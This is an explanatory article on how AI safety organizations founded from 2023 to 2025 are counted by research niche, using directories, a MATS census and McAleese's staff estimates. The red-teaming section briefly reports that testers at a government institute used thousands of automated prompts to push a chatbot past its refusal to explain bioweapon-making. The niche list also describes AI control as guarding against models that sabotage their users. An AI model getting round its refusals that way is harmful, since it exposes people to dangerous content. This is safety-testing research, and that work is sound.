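# Counting AI safety organizations by research niche, 2023 to 2025

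## What is counted, and why the unit matters

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through malfunction or deliberate misuse. For most of the 2010s, a small number of nonprofits, university groups and company teams did this work. Dozens of new organizations started between 2023 and 2025, and several people tried to list them by research niche, meaning the safety problem or method each one mainly works on. A common claim is that the new organizations clustered in evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability. Whether this claim holds depends partly on what is being counted.

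The wave of founding coincided with growing government attention to AI risk. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year heads of government met at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI risk. At the summit, in November 2023, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced a state institute for testing advanced AI. The United States set up its own the same year, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Before the summit, on 21 September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the field was turning away able people because existing organizations could not grow fast enough to hire them. Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, one of the new organizations, and admitted to being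 biased on the question.

### Who belongs on a list

A workable definition of an AI safety organization is a named group that has paid staff and a continuing programme of work, and that exists mainly to reduce harm from AI. Groups vary widely in how well they fit this definition.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, fits well. It is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free model access they provide.

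Goodfire, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter), is harder to classify. In February 2026 it announced $150 million of new investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's announcement *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* presents safe and steerable models as the goal, but gives equal prominence to scientific discovery, including a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Few people would classify the Alzheimer's research as AI safety, but anyone listing organizations has to include the whole company or leave it out.

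Government bodies are difficult to count for a different reason, because a single directory entry can cover a broad range of work. The UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading models before and after release. It also studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, how to oversee them if they do not, how they influence people's opinions, and how society could absorb shocks from AI.

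It is unclear who counts as a member of a university safety group, since professors and students often work on safety only part of the time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organizations with their founding years and estimated staff, gives 10 staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A researcher at the center replied that 18 was closer, and added that many academics work on safety in groups that do not call themselves safety groups.

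Teams inside the companies that build AI also do safety research. Anthropic, for example, has an alignment science team ("alignment" means that a system's behaviour matches what people intend). When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said, as quoted by VentureBeat, that simulated high-stakes tests were becoming a significant focus for this team. Such a team may do more safety research than most nonprofits, but it is not a legal entity and publishes no accounts. If a list includes the parent company instead, it will give the company's founding date, which can be years before the team's.

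### The niches

**Evaluations**, or evals, test what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. One of the UK institute's evals tests whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and how fast. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster than a person.

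**Red-teaming** means attacking or provoking an AI system to find its failures. The same newspaper watched four of the institute's staff try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so the team used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. When the institute finds such a weakness, it tells the developer, which tries to fix it.

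Evaluations and red-teaming overlap. An evaluator usually wants a measurement that allows comparison between models, whereas a red team may need only one successful attack. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines evaluations to include assessments of a model's "vulnerability", which is also what a red team looks for. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined red-teaming as organized testing meant to find weaknesses in an AI system, which would also cover many evaluations. Some lists have no red-teaming label and instead use **AI security** for work on protecting AI systems against attack and misuse.

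**Interpretability** is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. A language model is a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so its developers can see what it produces without knowing why. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognizable, such as a concept or a habit. Goodfire's researchers identified the parts of a model involved in hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, and used that information in further training. Goodfire reports that this cut hallucinations by half.

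Plenty of safety work lies outside these niches:

- **AI control** starts from the assumption that a model may be working against its users, and looks for ways to get useful work out of it while blocking sabotage.
- **Agent foundations** is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.
- **Value learning** covers methods by which an AI system could work out what people want when they have not spelled it out.
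- **Scalable oversight** deals with supervising systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

Many organizations work in several niches at once. In a May 2024 post marking its first birthday, Apollo Research introduced itself as an evaluation organization, but it also reported three papers by its interpretability team and described a small governance team. Single-label classification, which gives each organization exactly one niche, would put Apollo under "evals" and leave out its interpretability work. Multi-label classification allows several niches per organization, so the niche totals add up to more than the number of organizations. A list may also have a residual category, such as "misc", for whatever fits nowhere else. Labels also go out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's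 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of four outside groups, including METR and Apollo, that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards.

### Four units

Organizations are the easiest thing to count, because a name and a website are enough to identify one. But a group of two people counts the same as an institute of two hundred.

Counting staff instead of organizations corrects for size. The usual measure is the full-time equivalent (FTE), in which two people working half time count as one. Staff figures also depend on which roles are included. The AI Security Institute describes itself as having more than 100 technical staff, while a job advertisement for its director gives a total of about 200 people, including those in policy, operations and national security. Both figures can be right, but a comparison with a nonprofit has to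 count the same roles at both organizations.

Money shows what funders and investors are willing to back. Itemized grants, which record the sum and the recipient, are the most detailed evidence and reveal much more about niches than a funder's yearly total. Grant records omit venture capital, such as Goodfire's, and the free model access that METR receives. The UK institute has £66 million a year and passes some of it on to others, and METR names it as a funder, so simply adding up budgets would count some money twice.

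The remaining unit is publications. An output count tallies papers and posts by topic, and it can include work that a list of organizations would miss, such as a single safety paper from a general machine-learning department. People who count this way often group the papers into research agendas, lines of work with shared methods or aims that may span many organizations. Output counts miss confidential work, so they probably understate how much evaluators do. The UK institute keeps much of its research private. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

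Which niche looks largest can depend on the unit counted. Suppose a field consists of one evaluator and five interpretability groups. The evaluator has 60 staff, spends $15 million a year and publishes 12 papers. Each interpretability group has 4 staff, spends $600,000 and publishes 5 papers.

| Unit | Evaluator | Five interpretability groups together | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
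| Organizations | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Staff (FTE) | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Money per year | $15 million | $3 million | 17% |
| Publications | 12 | 25 | 68% |

Interpretability accounts for most of this field's organizations and papers, but evaluations account for most of its staff and money. Reports of 83% and 17% would both describe the same six organizations correctly, but a reader who saw only one figure would get the wrong idea of the other.

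### Stock, flow, share and level

The claim about bunching concerns a flow, the number of new organizations that opened in a given period. Most directories record a stock, the number active on the day of the count. Suppose that at the start of 2023 a field has 20 organizations, including 4 in interpretability and 4 in agent foundations. Over the next three years, founders open 12 more, 6 in interpretability and none in agent foundations, and 2 organizations in other niches close. Interpretability then makes up half of the flow (6 of 12) but only a third of the stock (10 of 30).

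Agent foundations fell from 20% of the field to 13%, although the number of organizations in the niche stayed the same. People who worry that a niche is being abandoned and people who worry that it isn't keeping up with the rest of the field tend to cite the same falling percentage. Only the absolute number of organizations shows which is happening.

Closures make it harder to calculate the flow from a present-day directory, since an organization that opened in 2023 and shut in 2024 will not be listed. Changes of direction can also complicate the count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, both as a technical organization that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organization founded in 2024.

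### Who wants the numbers

Readers need different columns depending on what they are deciding. Funders deciding where a grant would do the most good want to know how much money a niche already has. Job seekers need the number of jobs more than the number of organizations, because a niche with one big employer may be a better prospect than a niche with five groups that cannot afford to hire. Policy staff want to know whether anyone is equipped to do the work they might commission or require. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts research priorities by policy area, and a count of organizations by niche is the natural comparison. Founders want to know how crowded a niche is before entering it.

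In a 2023 post addressed to founders, funders and researchers, Hobbhahn set a target for the number of staff in AI safety and treated new organizations as a means of reaching it. Hobbhahn guessed, without a solid method, that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable candidates as places. The low end counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high end included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn then compared the field, at perhaps 100 to 500 full-time people, with the Manhattan Project's 130,000. If making AI safe was a job of that size, the workforce had to grow about a thousandfold. Hobbhahn thought existing organizations might manage a tenfold increase every four years, but that the pace needed was closer to tenfold every two years, which would probably take new organizations. Fifty new groups of three people would greatly increase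 a count of organizations but add only 150 people to the workforce.

Hobbhahn also proposed that funders offer a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, for a team of up to five, to cover about a year of research. The obvious objection was that the field lacked good research agendas for new teams to pursue. Hobbhahn answered that a team could spend its first year or so replicating or extending other people's work and develop its own ideas later. That is sensible advice, but a founder who follows it will start in a niche that already has work to extend. Hobbhahn named evals and interpretability as "obvious examples" of research that could already learn from existing AI systems.

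## Public directories and maps of organizations

The best-known public directory of AI safety organizations started in 2023 as aisafety.world, an illustrated map of research organizations, training programmes, funders, career services, forums, podcasts and YouTube channels. Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, paid for it through a bounty. Its entries came from an open spreadsheet, and anyone could suggest a correction by commenting there, filling in a form or joining a Discord channel. When a reader asked who would pay for upkeep, the map's creator knew of no plans beyond the bounty.

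Nonlinear also paid for a companion map of AI governance at aigov.world, which readers could correct in the same way. One commenter on the announcement post, *Interactive AI Governance Map*, thought the map might soon need a section for grassroots advocacy groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to pause AI development.

In April 2025, Robertson announced a redesigned map with 16 categories at AISafety.com/map (*Map of AI Safety v2*, 2025). The site runs on very little money, and its makers wrote in *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety* that they relied on volunteers and on one contributor paying out of pocket.

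Four days after the launch, a reader asked whether the map's omission of Tarbell, which trains and funds journalists who cover AI, was intentional. It was an oversight, and Robertson added Tarbell. A map like this can only include organizations that somebody involved has heard of, so it is more likely to miss groups outside the readership of AI safety forums.

### Rules of inclusion

*AI Safety World* sets three criteria for entries on aisafety.world. An entry must aim to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. It must have produced at least one output towards that aim, such as a research paper or an infrastructure project, and must still be active, with more output to come. The editors may make exceptions for new groups, especially training programmes, whose founders have a good track record.

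These conditions affect any count by niche. The existential risk condition would exclude a company that sells red-teaming to banks and isn't particularly concerned with human extinction, even if it uses the same methods as a nonprofit. The output condition delays the listing of research groups. A group that opened in late 2025 and is still writing its first paper could be missing in early 2026, while a training programme of the same age might already have an entry.

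The editors usually group individuals with their organization or research agenda, but they had not settled when a person deserves a separate entry.

### What the categories group together

The AISafety.com map had 312 entries on 25 March 2026. Some entries have several categories, so the table shows how many entries list each category first and how many list it at all.

| Category | Listed first | Listed at all |
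|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 | 44 |
| Empirical research | 34 | 47 |
| Funding | 33 | 36 |
| Governance | 31 | 45 |
| Research support | 25 | 27 |
| Conceptual research | 23 | 27 |
| Blog | 20 | 20 |
| Strategy | 19 | 29 |
| Advocacy | 16 | 23 |
| Resource | 15 | 15 |
| Career support | 12 | 15 |
| Video | 12 | 13 |
| Capabilities research | 9 | 12 |
| Newsletter | 9 | 10 |
| Forecasting | 8 | 9 |
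| Podcast | 6 | 7 |

The map lists far fewer than 312 organizations. Blogs, newsletters, podcasts and video channels account for 47 entries, more than empirical research does. Other entries include individual researchers, a career guide and a deck of flashcards. Some organizations appear more than once. The Center on Long-Term Risk has separate entries for itself, its fund and its fellowship, and AISafety.com has six entries.

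The two categories for safety research group organizations by how they work. Empirical researchers run experiments on AI systems, and conceptual researchers work mostly on theory. The empirical category therefore includes METR, an evaluator; Goodfire, an interpretability company; Redwood Research, which works on AI control; and Compassion in Machine Learning, which tries to make models more compassionate towards sentient beings.

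Interpretability work also appears outside the empirical category. The Alignment Research Center, which is trying to formalize explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour, is listed under conceptual research. Neuronpedia, a platform with tools for interpretability research, is listed primarily as a "resource".

Evaluators are even more scattered. The UK's AI Security Institute appears only under governance, as does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests the security of AI systems. Gray Swan, a company that makes tools that automatically assess the risks of models, has "capabilities research" as its first category, as do OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A search for evaluators limited to the 34 entries whose first category is empirical research would miss the UK institute.

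The short descriptions on the map help a little. Of those 34 entries, five mention evaluations, four mention interpretability and one mentions red-teaming. Two entries mention two niches each, so eight organizations (24%) mention at least one. This is a minimum, because a description can fit a niche without naming it. Palisade Research, for example, investigates how well AI systems can hack, which is an evaluation by any ordinary definition. Transluce builds tools for understanding AI systems and arguably belongs under interpretability. Adding these two raises the share to 29%, and a more generous reader could find others.

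The result also depends on the denominator. The 34 entries are 11% of the whole map, but 60% of the 57 entries that begin with either empirical or conceptual research. Anyone who claims that new organizations bunched in a few technical niches needs to state whether the total includes training programmes, funders and podcasts.

Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 entries from 16 countries. It has an "Evals" label but puts interpretability work under a broad "Technical" label, so readers cannot use it to compare the two niches. The entries are also unreliable. Failure First marks all of them as active, but one under "Evals" is, according to its own note, a joint project and not a standalone organization. Another duplicates Redwood Research, and more than a dozen have a note that someone may still need to check whether safety is their mission.

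### The MATS census

In spring 2026, MATS, which runs a research programme pairing newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, paid an independent contractor to map the field. Over several weeks, the contractor tried to find every organization working on AI safety, whether through research, policy, training or something else, and to determine or estimate its headcount and annual spending. Nearly all the information came from public sources.

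MATS owns the dataset, and the compiler expected MATS to publish a formal report later in 2026. The compiler left the findings, including any totals by niche, for that report, but published some personal notes that MATS has not endorsed. The notes are useful mainly for the problems they describe.

Even a complete breakdown by niche would count the organizations that existed in spring 2026, not those founded between 2023 and 2025. The compiler expected a large amount of new funding to arrive soon after that spring.

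The compiler found many websites that someone had apparently set up in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned. They typically had a statement about the importance of the problem, a call to action and contact details. The compiler gave Legal Safety Lab, which is on the AISafety.com map, as an example, but noted that it may be doing some work quietly. The Alliance for Secure AI Action had a similar-looking site, with a call to action and republished news articles, but it had nine staff and launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025.

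Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, is a more extreme case. It had raised $3 billion and employed an estimated 50 people, but its public output seemed to be only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. The compiler at first suspected that somebody else had taken the web address. A count based only on websites could easily exclude this company and include several inactive projects.

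Some active bodies have no staff. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, is a network of existing institutions and experts that represents China in international discussions and advises its government. The compiler says it has almost no budget. A count that requires paid staff would exclude it, but a list of governance bodies would be less complete without it.

The compiler noticed that Nick Fitz held senior positions at four organizations: Lucid Computing, Seldon Labs, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs. Fitz had long funded safety groups, and funders often take on leadership or advisory roles in the groups they support. Adding up staff pages would count such a person several times. Contractors lead to undercounting, and the compiler noted that no organization's headcount included the compiler.

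Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, receives and manages money for AI safety projects that may have no legal entity of their own. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, pays living stipends to some researchers and helps Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, administer grants. Including the Initiative's whole budget risks double counting, but leaving it out could miss spending that appears in nobody else's accounts.

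Intermediaries make it especially hard to count organizations by niche, because money that pays for interpretability research may appear in the accounts of an organization that does none. The Berkeley initiative also supports work on risks unrelated to AI, so a census has to estimate what fraction of its budget goes to AI safety.

**Part-time organizations.** Non-Trivial runs a programme for young researchers interested in biosecurity, climate change, global health and other problems. An estimated 10 to 25% of its funding and effort goes to AI risk. For an organization with 20 staff, that would be two to five full-time equivalents. The compiler found it odd to describe a fifth of a general fellowship as part of the AI safety field, and expected such cases to become much more common as AI safety became a mainstream concern.

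The staff list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had the same problem. It listed 25 full-time equivalents for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of highly advanced AI, which would be about six people. The list's author answered that such fractions were guesses.

The compiler thought of AI safety mainly as preventing human extinction or disempowerment, and was surprised to find the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions and similar crises linked to chatbot use. Other groups in the notes study how to share the economic gains from AI or design chips whose use outsiders can verify. There are reasonable arguments for including all of these groups, but each adds to the total without adding to evaluations, red-teaming or interpretability.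 A broader definition of AI safety therefore makes those three niches a smaller share of the total, even if they haven't changed.

### Organizations that have closed

Directories that drop closed organizations give a misleading picture of the past, an effect known as survivorship bias. Older groups have had more time to close, so the founding of new ones can seem to speed up when it has not. Suppose founders open 12 organizations every year, and a quarter of all those still open close during each following year. At the end of the fifth year, a directory of active organizations would look like this:

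| Year of founding | Opened | Still listed after year five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |

Counting the surviving groups by founding year would make it look as if the founding rate had tripled. Real closure rates may be much lower, which would make the effect smaller but not change its direction.

Survivorship can also make founders look more bunched than they were. Suppose ten evaluation groups and ten agent foundations groups opened in 2023, and one evaluation group and five agent foundations groups had closed by 2026. The directory would list nine evaluation groups and five agent foundations groups, so evaluations would seem to have attracted 64% of these founders when the true figure was half. If evaluation groups closed more often than agent foundations groups, the directory could instead hide bunching in evaluations.

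Keeping an organization on the list can be misleading too. Ought was a nonprofit research lab that built Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers. In September 2023 it turned Elicit into a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. According to a friend of Elicit's founders, Ought was left with about $8 million from selling its shares in the company and has since donated to other projects. In March 2026 the AISafety.com map still listed Ought under empirical research, though by then it had more in common with a funder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's entry, by contrast, is up to date, with governance as the first category, but someone using the map to reconstruct the field of 2023 could easily overlook the institute's earlier technical research.

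Robertson thought it useful to keep discontinued projects visible and gave the new map a "graveyard" for them. Researchers can use it to recover some of the missing organizations, but not those that closed before anyone listed them. To reconstruct the field in a given year, they also need to know when each organization opened and closed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has a column for the year of closure, so its list still includes the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which was founded in 2005 and closed in 2024.

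## A list with founding dates and staff estimates

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which Stephen McAleese published in September 2025, contains two tables. One gives the founding year, category and estimated staff size of about 70 organizations that do technical AI safety research. The other covers non-technical organizations, which work on policy, governance and advocacy.

McAleese mainly wanted to know how fast the field was growing, so the post charts all organizations by category but doesn't break down the new ones. The technical table has enough detail for readers to make that breakdown themselves.

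### The 2022 estimate

McAleese first estimated the field's size in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). Other estimates at the time varied widely. A Vox article estimated that about 50 people worked full time on technical safety in 2020. The careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500.

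McAleese listed organizations and estimated the number of full-time researchers at each. The most reliable source was a web page naming an organization's researchers, followed by people who worked there, author counts from its papers and posts, and LinkedIn. The totals were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100.

Each estimate had a lower and an upper bound. Adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately gave a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total. This range is probably too wide, since some guesses would have been too high and others too low.

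The largest technical entry was a catch-all row called "Other", with 80 people, including independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes such as MATS. McAleese had at first based this figure on the number of authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. A reader checked who had written that year's top posts and found that about half of these writers already worked for organizations on the list. McAleese then checked each author from a six-month period and arrived at 80.

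The 2025 list has no such row. A few individuals have their own entries, but most independent researchers and students are missing. The 2022 total of 277 researchers includes 80 from a category that McAleese later dropped, so it is not directly comparable with the 2025 total of about 600.

### Building the 2025 list

For the new list, Ryan Kidd of MATS shared data on safety organizations. McAleese looked for more with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. McAleese then estimated each organization's staff from its website, LinkedIn, and the people who had worked on its publications. The final figures were educated guesses. For large AI developers such as Google DeepMind, McAleese used published research and tried to count only teams that spent all their time on safety.

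The result was about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 altogether. McAleese's total for 2022 was about 400.

Other people have since reused the list, so its small errors matter. The first version gave a technical total of 645 FTEs, although its rows added up to 649. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced the two rows with one row of 30 and changed the total to 629. The text still gives 70 organizations, 67 of them active, but the table now has 69, 66 of them active. The active organizations have 604 FTEs.

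Each organization has exactly one category. McAleese reported that the three largest, by both organizations and staff, were "misc", LLM safety and interpretability. LLM safety means work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The current table supports that ranking for organizations, with 16 in misc, 15 in LLM safety and 10 in interpretability. By staff, the order is different:

| Category | Organizations | FTEs |
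|---|---|---|
| Misc | 16 | 200 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| LLM safety | 15 | 87 |
| RL safety | 3 | 29 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| Agent foundations | 4 | 18 |
| Ten smaller categories | 13 | 52 |

("RL safety" concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.)

Misc is a very mixed catch-all category. According to McAleese, it mostly covers experimental research that is not purely about language models, such as scalable oversight, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and making systems robust to hostile inputs. It also includes MATS and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts people from many organizations. The list has no red-teaming category, so red-teaming is probably split between misc, LLM safety and AI security.

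### Growth rates and staff in past years

McAleese fitted exponential curves to data on technical AI safety organizations from 2010 to 2025. The number of organizations grew by 24% a year, doubling about every 3.2 years. Staff grew by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years.

The staff curve uses McAleese's single staff estimate for each organization, made for 2025, for every year since the organization's founding, which is a doubtful assumption. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 safety staff in the table, so the model gives it 30 safety staff in 2010. The model's total for the whole field in 2015 is about 50 people. A reader who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

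The model's error can be large even for a young organization such as METR. The model lists 31 staff for METR in each year from 2023 to 2025, but METR's *Head of People*, a job advertisement online by October 2024, described a team of about 20. METR then grew by roughly half in about a year, while the model shows no growth.

If no organization ever grows, total staff can rise only when a new one opens, so the 21% is closer to a rate of founding, weighted by each organization's size in 2025. It probably understates staff growth, because overstating past staff makes the later increase look smaller. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organization grew steadily from zero, and estimated growth of 28% a year. Because the method changed, the fall from 28% to 21% is not good evidence of a slowdown.

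McAleese also compared the new figures with those from the 2022 model, which predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, about 20% below the new estimate of 604. The forecast for organizations was much further off. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* projected growth of 14% a year, from 20 technical organizations in 2022 to 40 in 2029, but the 2025 table already lists 66 active ones.

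Much of that difference comes from finding older groups. The 2025 table has 39 organizations founded in 2022 or earlier, almost twice as many as McAleese counted in 2022. Another reader noticed that estimates for past years kept going up. For 2016, the old post showed fewer than 50 technical researchers and the new one showed more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been there for years, the 2025 total might also be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese replied that the new list was longer and that the constant-staff assumption had also raised the earlier figures. Both explanations are right, but the additions to the list were the reader's reason for suspecting that the 2025 total might be too low.

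The founding years themselves are more reliable than the staff history, though not perfect. In 2022 McAleese called the dates for some university groups rough guesses, and Sam Bowman's group at New York University has a founding year of 2020 in the old post and 2022 in the new one. Taken at face value, the table shows this pattern:

| Year of founding | Technical organizations | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
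| Before 2020 | 13 | 134 |
| 2020 | 3 | 20 |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 24 |

(The staff column includes three organizations that had closed by 2025, with 25 FTEs between them.)

The surge in new organizations began in 2021, before ChatGPT and the Bletchley Park summit. The list includes 26 organizations founded from 2020 to 2022 and 30 founded from 2023 to 2025.

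### The 30 organizations dated 2023 to 2025

Those 30 newer organizations have 243 FTEs. Interpretability has the most organizations of any category, but evaluations has the most staff:

| Category | Founded before 2023: organizations | Founded before 2023: FTEs | Founded 2023–2025: organizations | Founded 2023–2025: FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 0 | 0 | 3 (10%) | 100 (41%) |
| Interpretability | 3 (8%) | 57 (15%) | 7 (23%) | 65 (27%) |
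| AI security | 1 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 4 (13%) | 18 (7%) |
| LLM safety | 9 (23%) | 67 (17%) | 6 (20%) | 20 (8%) |
| All others | 26 (67%) | 259 (67%) | 10 (33%) | 40 (16%) |
| Total | 39 | 386 | 30 | 243 |

The three evaluators on this list all date from 2023: the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, METR, with 31, and Apollo Research, with 19. In interpretability, Goodfire has 29 FTEs and Transluce has 15, while Timaeus, Tilde, Guide Labs, Simplex and Decode Research have 21 between them. Six of these seven interpretability groups opened in 2024.

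The four AI security organizations are Realm Labs, Palisade Research, Virtue AI and Gray Swan, with 3 to 6 FTEs each. The six LLM safety organizations are similarly small. The remaining ten include LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which provides office space and programmes for researchers. These two have 10 FTEs each, and the other eight have 20 in total.

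The figures support the common claim that new organizations bunch in a few niches fairly well, if AI security is used as a proxy for red-teaming. Evaluations, interpretability and AI security account for 14 of the 30 new organizations (47%) and 183 of their 243 FTEs (75%), compared with 4 of the 39 organizations founded before 2023 (10%) and 60 of their 386 FTEs (16%).

Most of the new organizations are tiny, and the median has between 3 and 4 FTEs. The five largest, which are the three evaluators plus Goodfire and Transluce, have 144 FTEs, or 59% of the total. Interpretability accounts for 5 of the other 25 organizations (20%) and 21 of their 99 FTEs (21%), about the same as LLM safety. Staff are concentrated in evaluations and interpretability largely because a few organizations became much bigger than the rest, so the concentration is not evidence that most founders chose those niches.

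### Comparing the new organizations with older ones

The zero for evaluations before 2023 overstates the change. METR formed in 2023 when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), which reprinted an article from The New York Times. At least some of the people were therefore already in the field, but a list with one label per organization can't show a team inside a larger nonprofit. Older organizations that McAleese put under misc or LLM safety may also have done testing.

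How much interpretability has grown depends on which older organizations it is compared with. The three earlier interpretability organizations, all founded in 2021 or 2022, are Anthropic (40 FTEs) and two university groups led by David Bau and Max Tegmark (17 FTEs combined). They make up 12% of the organizations founded from 2020 to 2022 (3 of 26) and 23% of those organizations' FTEs (57 of 252). Among organizations founded from 2023 to 2025, interpretability's share roughly doubled to 23%, while its share of FTEs rose only slightly, to 27%.

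Anthropic accounts for most of the difference. McAleese classified all 40 of its safety staff as working on interpretability, although the company also has an alignment science team. Without Anthropic, interpretability had only 17 of 212 FTEs (8%) in the organizations from 2020 to 2022, which makes the later rise to 27% look steep.

Misc shrank more than any other category. It covers 14 of the 39 organizations founded before 2023 and 180 of their 386 FTEs, but only 2 of the 30 newer ones, with 20 FTEs. New organizations may be more specialized than old ones were, or they may have had time for only one line of work so far, and some may broaden later. McAleese recorded each organization's category once, in 2025, so the table doesn't show what the older ones worked on when they opened.

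### Checking the largest staff figures

A few staff estimates matter far more than the rest, and readers can partly check them against the organizations' own figures. Most of those figures are from 2026, so some of the differences from the estimates reflect hiring after September 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute matters most because it has half the FTEs in new evaluation organizations. McAleese gave it 50 technical FTEs and listed another 25 in the non-technical table. Using 100 technical FTEs instead of 50, the low end of the institute's own figure, would raise evaluations to 150 of 293 FTEs, or 51%. Leaving out the institute would lower evaluations to 50 of 193, or 26%, and make interpretability the largest category, with 34%.

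A list could reasonably leave out the institute. The British government set it up with public money, so we can learn little from its size about what independent founders wanted to work on or which groups private donors were willing to fund. A count of people who test advanced AI systems should include it, though not all of its technical staff do evaluations.

The figure of 31 for METR looks about right for September 2025. The Star reported in April 2026 that METR had 30 people. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff, as well as leaders and policy staff, so McAleese's 31 probably included people in operations and policy. If so, the table compares METR's entire staff with only the technical staff of the UK institute, which makes METR look larger relative to the institute than it is.

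Apollo Research has grown quickly since McAleese estimated its staff at 19. A 2026 job advertisement, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, describes a team of about 35 and a new office in San Francisco. Its team page lists people in governance, operations, infrastructure, and monitoring and product as well as science, so it would be inaccurate to count all of them as evaluators. The organization also advises governments and is building a security tool to monitor AI agents.

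The main interpretability figure to check is Goodfire's staff estimate of 29. Goodfire had 40 employees in mid-2026, according to the job-market site TrueUp, which is a weaker source than a company's own staff list. Some of those employees presumably work on scientific discovery rather than safety.

The estimates for small organizations are harder to check, and each one matters less. But the AI security total is only 18 FTEs, so it is sensitive to modest errors. If each of the four organizations were twice as big as McAleese estimated, the category's share would rise from 7% to 14%.

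### Criticisms of the coverage

The most detailed criticism came from Ben, the researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI who had also corrected the center's staff figure. Ben argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations rather than people working on AI safety, and so had left out many academics. The count also included some staff at those organizations who do other work, but Ben expected the missing people to outnumber them.

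McAleese agreed that the count was only a proxy for the size of the field, since it leaves out people such as a researcher who splits their time between ordinary tests of language models and new alignment methods. McAleese considered adding an "other" category for such people. Ben replied that the problem went beyond part-time work, because some academics focus almost entirely on safety and still do not use the label.

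The center's entry also shows how rough the estimates are. McAleese had estimated 25 researchers there in 2022, and the apparent fall to 10 could easily be due to an error in one or both estimates.

Ben also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The technical table has one entry from mainland China, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese relied on data from MATS and on web searches, which may have favoured English-speaking organizations. McAleese asked readers to suggest groups to add. Ben recommended starting with Chinese research institutes, and also mentioned American programmes on "responsible AI", some of which might qualify depending on the definition of AI safety. Ben thought the post would be clearer if it stated its rules for inclusion and explained how McAleese had collected the data.

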